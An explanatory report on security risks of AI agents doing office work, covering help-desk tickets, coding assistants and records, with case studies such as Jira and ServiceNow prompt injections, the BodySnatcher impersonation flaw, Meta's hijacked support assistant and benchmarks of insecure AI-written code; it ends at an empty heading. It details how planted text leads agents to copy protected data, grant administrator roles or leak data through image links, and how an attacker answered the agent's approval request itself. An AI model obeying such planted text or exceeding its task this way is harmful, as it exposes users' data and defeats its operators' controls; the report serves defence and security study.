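# Security risks of using language models for routine office work: IT tickets, coding and data processing

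## How language models do routine office work and why the text they read is a security risk

A language model is trained on large amounts of text and responds to text with text, code or commands for other software. Organisations use language models for much routine office work, including sorting IT support requests, writing and reviewing software, and extracting, summarising and updating records. Agents now do much of this work. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take several actions in a row towards a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a ticket, querying a database or sending an email.

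Routine office tasks can be a security risk, even if a mistake such as a wrongly sorted ticket usually wastes only an afternoon. An agent that sorts tickets reads text from strangers, has a login to internal systems, and writes to records that other people and programs rely on. Some of those records feed mission-critical processes, meaning ones whose failure stops an organisation's essential function or seriously harms people. Even military planning depends on routine administrative work. Anyone who deploys such a system, or judges whether it is fit for use, therefore has to determine whether a dull task is also low-risk.

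### Tickets, code and records

An IT ticket is a logged request for help. Suppose an employee writes that she cannot open the finance team's shared folder. An AI agent on the service desk reads the ticket, looks up her account and department, and searches earlier tickets for the same fault. It then either adds her to the group that has access or passes the ticket, with a summary, to a technician. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) lists service-desk management among the uses of agents that had developed quickly.

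In software work the item is often an "issue", which is a bug report or feature request in a project's tracker. A developer asks a coding agent to look into one. The agent reads the issue, opens the relevant files, changes a few lines, runs the tests and submits a pull request (a proposed change for other developers to review and merge).

Records work covers documents such as customer files, CVs, contracts and invoices. For example, an accounts clerk gives an assistant a supplier's invoice. The assistant extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, compares them with the purchase order, and writes an entry into the accounting system.

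### How many organisations do this

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were most often scaling agents in IT (12% of all respondents), followed by knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%). In answer to a separate question about coding agents, about two in ten said they were scaling them, and 31% did at the large organisations.

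Official US figures for the whole economy are lower because they include very small firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses said they had used AI of any kind in the previous two weeks, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. The large-firm figure had reached 40.7% by early October, according to a six-survey average that the software developer Simon Willison calculated from the bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The latest overall figure, for 19 October to 1 November, is 24.2%, as reported in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. This figure is harder to interpret because the bureau had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" in the question with "Super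 Intelligence", following an executive order, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%.

Other surveys give far higher numbers. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. In the United States, 78% of their firms used some AI, and across the four countries 41% used language models to generate text. The Census Bureau's US figure for the same winter was about 20%. The gap is presumably due to differences in who answered and how the question was worded.

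Some organisations are exposed to the security risks of AI without having decided to adopt it. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function, and the two groups did not fully overlap. Preparation also seems to lag behind adoption. In a 2026 Cisco report, most organisations planned to deploy agents, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that few organisations are prepared.

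*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), from the payments company Ramp, reports that engineering teams still accounted for 72% of its customers' AI spending in October 2026, counting only spending that Ramp could assign to a department. But the share for customer support and related operations rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and support queues contain text written by outsiders.

### What happens when an agent handles an item

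Take the ticket about the finance folder again. Products differ in detail, but the sequence is much the same in all of them.

1. Something starts the run. A new ticket arrives, or a technician presses a button to get a summary.
2. Software around the model assembles its input. This includes the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the ticket, and whatever records the software has retrieved, such as the employee's account entry, earlier tickets and a help article. All of it becomes one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.
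3. The model produces a continuation, one token after another. The continuation may be prose for a person to read. It may also be a tool command, which is text in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments: add this user to that group.
4. Ordinary software picks up the command and executes it under some account's permissions. The account may belong to the employee, to the technician, or to the agent itself. The directory server receives a valid login and a well-formed request, and nothing in the request indicates which sentence of the input led to it.
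5. The result goes back into the input, and the model produces the next step, until the ticket is closed or in someone else's hands.

The permissions in step 4 set the upper limit on what can go wrong. This is why the old rule of least privilege gives a program only the access its task needs. Many products also offer a supervised mode, in which a person must approve an agent's action before the software carries it out.

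Outsiders can influence the agent at step 2 through untrusted text, which is any text the model reads that comes from someone with no authority over the task. Office work involves a lot of it, such as the body of an email, a bug report, a supplier's PDF or the "additional comments" box on a web form. An organisation's attack surface consists of all the points at which an outsider can influence a system or take data from it. When only people read the comments box, it added little to that surface beyond the risk that someone would be deceived. Once an agent reads it, text entered in the box can influence how the agent uses any tool it can call.

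### Instructions and data in one input

Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Many websites built their queries by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a command in SQL, the standard database language. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a search box could change the command, and so read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with empty slots, and the database interprets the command before the visitor's text goes into them. The database then treats that text purely as a value, whatever it contains, and cannot interpret it as part of the command.

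A language model receives its operator's policy and a stranger's email as one stretch of text. Prompt injection is text in that input that makes the model follow the writer's instructions instead of the operator's. The name dates from 2022 and deliberately refers to SQL injection, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now warns against taking the comparison too seriously. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, points out that a model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label the outside text, train the model to give the operator priority, or run a detector over the input. In David C's view, these methods all try to impose a distinction that the model itself does not make, so they can make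 an attack less likely but may never rule it out.

In one example from recruitment, a system scores CVs against a job description, and a candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the system to approve it for interview. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require the candidate to have access to the system. It differs from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own vendor's rules. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, but it puts the developers' own data and accounts at risk.

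Office work is harder to secure because a ticket is itself a request that the agent is meant to act on, and better labelling would not change that. An agent that never followed anything in a ticket would be safe from injections there, but it could not do its job. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, make the general point that the same sentence can be a legitimate request or an injection, depending on the user's task and the system's policies. For example, a document might contain a line telling its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That line is only content if the user wanted a summary, but it is a command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender also matters, since a request for confidential figures may be proper from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. The label "internal" does not guarantee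 that a request is safe, because a colleague may be dishonest or a mailbox may be stolen.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which the whole file consists of instructions. Users install files called "skills" to give an agent a procedure, such as how to make slides. The researchers planted harmful lines in 23 skills and paired these with ordinary tasks to make 202 test pairs. Up to 80% of attacks succeeded against leading models of the time. One planted line told the agent to back up each edited document to a central server. The wording doesn't show whether this is a legitimate backup or theft, because that depends on whether the company runs the server.

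Newer models resist prompt injection better, at least in tests that their makers commission. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which had tried 72 injection scenarios on Anthropic's coding agent in "auto mode", where software rather than the user decides which actions may proceed. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three current models. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he could not see how the mode would stop a malicious software package with ordinary-looking setup instructions. The result is strong, but even if the attempts were independent, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% (three divided by 720, the usual 95% bound), and real attackers do not pick their attempts at random from a test set. The test also covered only one vendor's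 coding agent, so the result may not apply to a help-desk agent that a company has assembled from separate components.

A successful injection turns the model into what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that someone without those permissions exploits. Developers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable" one. He concludes that designers should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. He adds that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

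### Three conditions for data theft

Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation without authorisation. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three conditions that together expose an agent to it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and some way to send data out. He advises removing at least one, since no filter catches every attack.

An ordinary ticket queue can meet all three conditions without anyone making a reckless decision. It accepts email or web forms so that customers and locked-out employees can reach it, which means strangers can write to it too. The agent can search the staff directory and earlier tickets because it could not diagnose much without them, and old tickets often contain network details, home addresses and sometimes passwords. The agent also replies to whoever submitted the ticket. An attacker then needs to submit a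 plausible complaint that includes instructions to look up private information and put it in the reply. Removing the reply tool may not be enough, because a link that a user clicks or an image that the screen loads from an outside server can carry stolen data in its web address.

In 2025, a connector between agents and the code-hosting site GitHub turned out to combine the three conditions in a single tool. It could read public issues, which are similar to IT tickets and which anyone may file, open private code, and create pull requests that exposed the private material. Another case that September involved customer records. Researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in a Salesforce web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, it added an image to its answer whose web address contained customers' email addresses.

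Attacks planted in stored text typically take effect after a delay, as in the Salesforce case. A second-order prompt injection sits in a record until a more privileged user's agent reads it. Researchers also found this pattern in ServiceNow's help-desk software. Chang and colleagues discuss a related attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a planted rule enters the assistant's long-term memory and can return in a later session as trusted guidance. A defence that checks only where text came from can miss the rule when it returns.

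Willison's conditions concern data theft, and an agent that does not meet them can still do harm. The CV attack works without any way to send data out, and so does an injection that marks a security ticket as resolved or changes the bank account in a supplier's record. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outbound network requests, but warned that injected text could still affect the accuracy of a response.

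### Attack, error and ordinary software flaws

Suppose the agent gives the wrong person access to the finance folder. This could be a deliberate attack, in which someone planted instructions in a ticket. It could be ordinary model error, in which the model mixed up two employees with similar names. Or it could be a conventional software flaw, in which the ticket system never checked whether the requester was entitled to the folder. That flaw did little harm while a technician looked at every request, but it does much more once an agent handles hundreds an hour.

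The access log entry could look the same in all three cases, but different evidence bears on each. A company can estimate the rate of model error by running the agent on a sample of past tickets. It can't estimate the rate of successful attacks this way, because an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. An accuracy of 99% on last year's tickets is almost no evidence of how the agent will handle a ticket written to defeat the system.

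Cumulative error is the total error that builds up when people or programs store, reuse and reprocess a model's outputs. Part of it may be silent corruption, a wrong change to a document or record that looks normal and raises no alarm. People who check the outputs catch fewer of these changes than one would hope because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

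The Noma researchers' attack on Salesforce relied partly on a conventional flaw, which could be repaired by conventional means. Salesforce had restricted the sites from which its pages could load images, but one domain on the allowed list had expired, and the researchers registered it. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on the links its agent may generate. Together, these changes closed the route by which the data had left, though they did not affect how the model handles planted text.

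## Automating help desks and IT tickets

When an organisation puts an agent on its help desk, the harm a hostile ticket can do depends largely on four choices: who may write to the queue, whose permissions the agent runs under, which other agents it may call, and which of its actions need a person's approval. If the organisation doesn't make these choices itself, the product's default settings apply. Most of the evidence comes from security researchers who attacked test systems they had set up themselves, but there has been at least one large real attack, on Meta's support assistant for Instagram in 2026.

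### Who may write to the queue

A help desk that serves customers or suppliers has to accept text from outsiders. In June 2025, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack that an outsider could carry out with a single ticket (*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, 2025). Their target was Jira Service Management, a ticketing product from the software company Atlassian. Atlassian had recently released a server that connects language models to its products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models tools.

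In the demonstration, an outsider submits a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer later uses a language model to process the ticket. The model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data that the outsider has no right to see, and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The outsider never has access to the MCP server. Willison (2025) called the attack a classic case of his "lethal trifecta", the three conditions for data theft. The data leaves through the ticket, so blocking outgoing email or web requests would not have stopped the theft.

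Waizel and colleagues also describe a slower attack, which they did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over the email account of a partner company and files a request for a new feature. When a product manager answers it with an automated reply, text planted in the request makes the agent add a comment to every open issue that links to a fake internal page. An employee who follows the link picks up malware. More things have to go right for this attack to work, but restricting a queue to trusted partners does not keep out someone who has taken over a partner's email account.

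The demonstration shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025) covered it using a report supplied by Cato, so the article does not independently confirm the result. Cato also sells a product that inspects and blocks this kind of tool call.

Deployers can easily underestimate who can write to a ticket queue. Companies often connect their support inbox to Jira so that incoming emails automatically become tickets, and Willison describes a Zenity Labs demonstration in which such a ticket reached a coding agent. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that customer databases have the same weakness.

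Some people who write to a support queue have no interest in internal data and simply want money. A customer can try to talk an agent into a refund or an upgrade that the company's policy does not allow. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, measured how often this works. The benchmark has 100 attack scripts spread over ten kinds of customer service, including an airline, a hotel front desk, a bank and a healthcare portal. The scripts use five techniques:

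- Role play gives the agent a persona with fewer obligations.
- Obfuscation disguises the request with encoding or messy formatting.
- Payload splitting divides the request into harmless-looking parts that the agent then combines.
- Adversarial suffixes add pressure or extra constraints at the end of the message.
- Instruction manipulation tries to cancel the operator's instructions outright.

Zhang sent each script to five widely used models and kept only the first reply from each. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it complied with the attack. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

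The type of service made the largest difference. Attacks on the airline agent succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with about 28% for the hotel and 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline. The rate was between 2% and 6% for the housing service, the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace. After adjusting for the type of service and the judge, Zhang estimated the following success rates by model:

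| Model | Adjusted success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so upgrading a support agent's model doesn't necessarily make the agent harder to manipulate. Payload splitting was the most effective technique, with a 26.2% success rate, and instruction manipulation was the least effective, at 10.2%. This suggests that a filter that blocks phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would miss the more successful attacks.

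These figures are more useful for comparison than as forecasts. The 100 scripts covered ten services, so the airline result rests on about ten scripts. The two judges were also models under test, although both ranked the techniques in the same order. The agents had no tools, so a reply counted as a success if it agreed to the customer's demand, even though a booking system might still have refused the refund. But real customers do not stop after one message. At a rate of 6.5% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 74% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a script that failed once will probably fail again, but a customer can keep changing the wording.

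### Under whose permissions the agent runs

An agent can use the permissions of the person who starts it, or it can have its own account. Agents in Now Assist, the set of AI features in ServiceNow's widely used ticketing platform, run by default with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, according to AppOmni, a company that sells security products for such platforms. The privileges of whoever wrote the text make no difference. This favours the attacker at a help desk, because the people who read tickets usually have more access than the people who write them, as the engineer in the Jira demonstration did.

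Giving the agent its own account avoids this dependence on the reader, but the account must then hold every permission that any ticket might require. This can go wrong, as it did with the support assistant that Meta introduced for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, which could help people who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the assistant sent a confirmation code to the attacker's address, followed by a password reset link. The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House account and that of a senior figure in the US Space Force.

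The attack affected 20,225 people, according to Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) cites internal documents that list roughly 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The Decoder initially reported that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Meta later stated, in a notice quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), that the attackers could log in only where the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication.

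Meta and its critics disagree about the cause. The Decoder treats the incident as prompt injection and, following the website The CyberSec Guru, as a textbook confused deputy. Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a separate piece of code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A request to send a reset link to a new address is an ordinary support request, so the attackers did not need to override any instructions, and ordinary code should have rejected it. But Meta had connected an assistant that anyone could talk to with a function that could give away an account, without making sure that this check worked. The incident is a confused deputy under either explanation, and a better-trained model would have been a poor substitute for the missing check.

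The other ServiceNow case involved a flaw that let an outsider impersonate one of the platform's users. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*.

ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack, so that employees can file tickets without logging in to ServiceNow. The platform therefore has to check that the outside program is genuine and establish who is typing. AppOmni found serious weaknesses in both checks in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The outside program identified itself with a fixed secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to all its customers. The platform then linked the person to a ServiceNow account by email address alone. An outsider who had the secret and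 knew an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator.

AppOmni considered the risk from this flaw alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could send support staff a deceptive message in the administrator's name, but could not see their reply. AI agents made the flaw far more serious, because AppOmni found an internal workflow that could start any active agent, even one not deployed to a chat channel. One agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any table, and it had the same identifier on every customer's system. In its test, AppOmni posed as the administrator and told this agent to create a user and give that user the administrator role. AppOmni then set a password through the normal "forgot password" page and logged in with full control of the platform.

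In BodySnatcher, the agent received an instruction that appeared to come from an administrator, and administrators are allowed to create users. This involved no prompt injection, so even a perfect injection filter would not have blocked it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* accordingly classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that also applies to software without AI.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the credentials and removing the agent. Customers who ran their own copies had to install an update. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known exploitation, and GCVE's entry also lists exploitation as "none". This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the platform treated an impersonator's actions as those of the real user,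 so a victim might not have noticed an attack.

AppOmni recommends requiring a second login factor whenever the platform links an outside identity to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation. It also advises reviewing new agents before deployment and removing unused ones. ServiceNow's administration tool can list agents idle for more than 90 days.

Ticketing systems can also have flaws unrelated to AI in the help desk, which leave an organisation exposed even if it secures its own AI agent perfectly. On 21 September 2026 attackers used an AI agent to break into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit that looks for software flaws and warns the owners of vulnerable systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the attackers' agent exploited two previously unknown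 flaws in Zammad, an open-source ticketing system. One allowed it to run code without logging in, and the other gave it full control of the server. It then reached other services and copied data, but DIVD had divided its network into segments, which limited the damage.

### Which other agents it may call

AppOmni used Now Assist to test whether an agent that only categorises tickets can do much harm, and published the results in November 2025. The researcher, Aaron Costello, set up several agents that only an administrator could use. One was ServiceNow's standard agent for categorising incidents, which reads a ticket and summarises it. Another was the standard record management agent, which can read, create and update records in any table of tasks, including tickets.

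Costello then created a user with very few rights. This user could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. The attack went as follows:

1. The low-privilege user filed a ticket and planted instructions in its description. These made the original task conditional on first copying the description of another, protected ticket into this one. They also suggested finding another agent if the first could not do the copying.
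2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with the new ticket. The agent read the description and followed the planted instructions.
3. The categorising agent could not do the copying alone, so the platform brought in the record management agent.
4. The record management agent worked with the administrator's permissions. It read the protected ticket and copied its description into the attacker's ticket.
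5. The low-privilege user opened the ticket, which they were entitled to read, and found the protected text in it.

This is a second-order prompt injection. The platform's access rules stopped the user from opening the protected ticket, but they couldn't stop an administrator's agent from copying its contents to a place the user could read. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make agents give a user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, he also made agents email data out of the organisation.

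Three default settings allowed the first agent to recruit the second:

- Both of the language models that customers could choose for Now Assist supported "agent discovery", the feature that lets one agent find others to help with a task.
- The platform automatically put agents in the same team if they were deployed to the same chat assistant.
- It marked every agent as discoverable when someone published it.

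One background component manages the flow of work and assigns tasks to agents, and another searches the team for the agent best suited to each task. AppOmni notes that most users, and even administrators, do not know these components exist. An administrator could therefore deploy a harmless agent and a powerful one to the same assistant without realising that text read by the first could control what the second does.

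AppOmni says that when it contacted ServiceNow, the company's security team confirmed that these behaviours were intended, and ServiceNow updated its documentation to make them clearer. That position is defensible in a narrow sense, because each component worked as designed and many customers will want agents to cooperate. But it leaves it to each customer to change the settings. By contrast, ServiceNow acknowledged BodySnatcher as a vulnerability and fixed it for the customers whose systems it hosts.

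AppOmni's main recommendation is to split agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. The categorising agent could still misread a ticket, but it would have no record management agent to call. AppOmni concedes that this doesn't remove the risk. An attacker whose injection succeeds could still use whatever the agents in that team can do. A deployer should therefore judge the safety of a categorising agent by the most powerful agent it can reach.

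AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents for actions that do not fit their original task, such as updating an unrelated record at the end of a categorising job. The article promotes AppOmni's own product for this, AgentGuard, which is a reason for some caution about the monitoring advice. The advice on teams is free to follow and does not depend on AppOmni's product.

### Which actions need approval

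ServiceNow's customers can set each tool to run autonomously or in supervised mode, which requires human approval. AppOmni states that attacks like the one on Now Assist succeed only if the tools run fully autonomously. It recommends supervised mode for any tool that can send email or create, read, update or delete records. In supervised mode, an administrator in Costello's test who had asked for a ticket to be categorised would have seen a request to copy text from a different ticket. That should look strange, but a busy administrator might not notice.

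A second setting can undo this protection. If someone sets the property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` to "true", any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those marked as supervised. The property is off by default, and AppOmni advises leaving it off. Anyone auditing a ServiceNow installation should check it, because the individual tools' settings are misleading when it is on.

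Approval also fails if the attacker can give it. In the BodySnatcher test, the tool that created records was in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before creating the user and again before assigning the administrator role. The platform sent these questions to an address that the attacker could not see, but the attacker waited eight to ten seconds and then told the agent to proceed, again in the administrator's name. A useful approval step therefore has to reach the real person by a route that the requester does not control, such as a prompt in a separate, authenticated session.

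The same principle applies to password resets, which the account's owner should approve. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the email address already on file or to a device the owner has already verified. The assistant could then handle the conversation, but an attacker could not complete the reset by typing something into it. This check can also be cheaper than human review because staff do not have to look at each request.

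Meta had a reason to keep its support tools running. It told Isaac and Tan that its automated support agents had increased by 30% the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in the previous year. After the attack, Meta disabled the affected tool and promised to repair the email check before relaunching it. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe, Meta decided to pause one experiment and leave all other products on. This response was proportionate if the missing check was the whole problem, but riskier if other recovery tools, which Meta was still reviewing, had similar gaps.

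Requiring approval for everything would remove most of the benefit of automation, so a deployer has to decide which actions need it. Setting a ticket's category or priority is usually easy to reverse, although if an agent wrongly marks a security report as minor, the reported problem can do damage before anyone looks at it. Changes to passwords, email addresses, roles and group membership should require approval or a fixed check, because they give someone access. So should any action that moves text from one person's ticket into another's, even though it looks like routine record-keeping.

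Refunds and credits fall in between. Zhang suggests stricter safeguards, verification or escalation to staff for the types of service where attacks succeed most often. An airline's refund tool could check the fare conditions and reject requests that don't meet them, leaving only exceptions for a person to approve. A customer who talked the agent into promising a refund would then not receive the money automatically, although the company might have to deal with their anger and the fact that they have the promise in writing.

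## Using coding assistants for everyday software work

A coding assistant, like a help-desk agent, reads text from outsiders and acts with someone's permissions. It also writes code that may stay in use for years, so its mistakes can outlast the session in which it made them. Four things can go wrong:

- The assistant writes code that works but that an attacker can exploit.
- It tells a developer to install a software package that does not exist, and an attacker registers the name.
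- It follows outside text while it has access to secrets or the right to release software.
- It leaks or destroys data although nobody is attacking.

Researchers have used large sets of tasks to measure how often language models write insecure code or refer to packages that don't exist. The evidence on the other failures comes mostly from individual incidents, plus one benchmark of malicious instruction files.

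### Code that works but is insecure

The home-automation program Home Assistant once had a web page that displayed its error log without checking whether the visitor had logged in, so anyone on the network could read the log. Flaws like this arise easily because people requesting a feature describe what users should see and rarely mention who should be kept out. Ordinary tests miss these flaws because they also check only what users should see. A test that opens the page and finds the log will pass even if strangers can open it too.

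Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from real cases of this kind:

1. They searched open-source projects for changes that had fixed a known security flaw.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix and removed the flawed feature.
3. A language model wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security.
4. A coding agent had to add the feature to the project. The projects average 236,000 lines of code.
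5. The researchers ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked, and another that the original flawed version fails.

The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The best agent in the original study used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked for 57% of the tasks, but was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, has since run newer models on SusVibes tasks. It tells each agent to follow security best practices but does not tell it that the task involves a security flaw. The table combines the company's launch results with results from *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The models ran in the coding tools Cursor, Codex and Claude Code.

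| Published | Tool and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| March 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 23.5% | 27% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
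| September 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

On this test, the best security score has more than doubled in six months, while the best score for working code has hardly changed, largely because it had little room left to improve. Even the leading agent still fails to produce secure code for more than 60% of the tasks.

Fable 5.1 left the flaw open in 57% of its working patches (proposed code changes), so Haynes compares merging a patch because it passes the project's tests to flipping a coin. The comparison is a fair warning about security-sensitive features, but it overstates the risk of an average patch. Zhao and colleagues selected only features for which a flawed version was known to pass the ordinary tests, and many routine changes, such as rewording a button, offer no comparable opportunity for a flaw.

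The fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Endor Labs removes solutions that a model appears to have memorised or looked up. This lowers Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%, and Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. Without the correction, Opus 5 would have scored higher than Fable 5.1. Another language model makes the final decision on each suspected case, so the correction may contain errors.

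Results from Veracode, another security testing vendor, look much less encouraging. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in Veracode's first report. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, while six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%.

Veracode contrasts this with syntax, which models now get right almost every time. But code with correct syntax follows the rules of the programming language and may still not do what the user asked. An average over many models can stay flat while the best ones improve, which may explain part of the difference from Endor Labs' results. Both companies benefit commercially from showing that AI-written code needs checking, but in both companies' tests, models were much better at producing usable code than secure code.

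In Veracode's tests, the models' success in avoiding security flaws varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection in 83%. They avoided cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in other visitors' browsers, in only 15%, and log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries into a log, in 12%. A company with limited time for security checks could therefore start by checking where its software displays or logs text from users.

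A deployer's choice of model and tool affects how much insecure code an assistant writes. A label such as "coding model" is little help in choosing the model. In Veracode's tests, coding-specialised models averaged 51% and general-purpose ones 52%. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5.0 wrote secure code for 19.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. With GPT-5.5, the tool had more effect on whether the code worked, with 87.2% working in Cursor and 61.5% in Codex. Its security scores in the two tools differed by only 3.4 points, and Plate notes that scores can vary by two or three points between identical runs.

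Deployers can also state their security requirements. Zhao and colleagues told agents which type of weakness to avoid, which improved security but reduced the share of working solutions by about seven percentage points. *BaxBench*, an older benchmark, tests models by having them write the server side of a web application and then attacking it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used 28 of its scenarios to test an assistant that received written security requirements from a structured collection. The assistant's code was about as secure as code from a prompt written to match the benchmark's attacks. This is promising because a company does not know in advance which attacks to name, but 28 scenarios is a small sample.

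### Comparison with human-written code

None of these tests shows that models write less secure code than people do. In SusVibes, a human programmer had already written a flawed version of every feature, so the human success rate on the first attempt is zero by design. The models' low scores show that they often fail where people have failed. A fair comparison would give programmers and models the same requests and hidden tests, on tasks not selected for human mistakes. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor the two vendors did this.

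Models can also improve security. One of Endor Labs' tasks involved a program that removes dangerous code from web text. The original program converted unusual characters into ordinary ones after cleaning the text, which could turn harmless-looking characters back into a working script. Fable 5.1 rewrote the function to convert characters first, as the maintainers' fix had. Its version also removed control characters that the maintainers' fix left in. Compagna found no sign that the agent had copied the solution.

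Models are also good at finding flaws in existing code. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 as comparable to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, at this task. Attackers can also use models to find flaws. A company benefits only if it fixes the flaws the model finds, and 82% of organisations already have a backlog of unfixed flaws, according to Veracode.

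The amount of code matters as well as its quality. Veracode estimates that AI now writes about half of new code in organisations that have adopted coding tools. If an assistant doubles a team's output without changing the flaw rate, the team ships twice as many flaws unless its review capacity also grows.

### Invented package names

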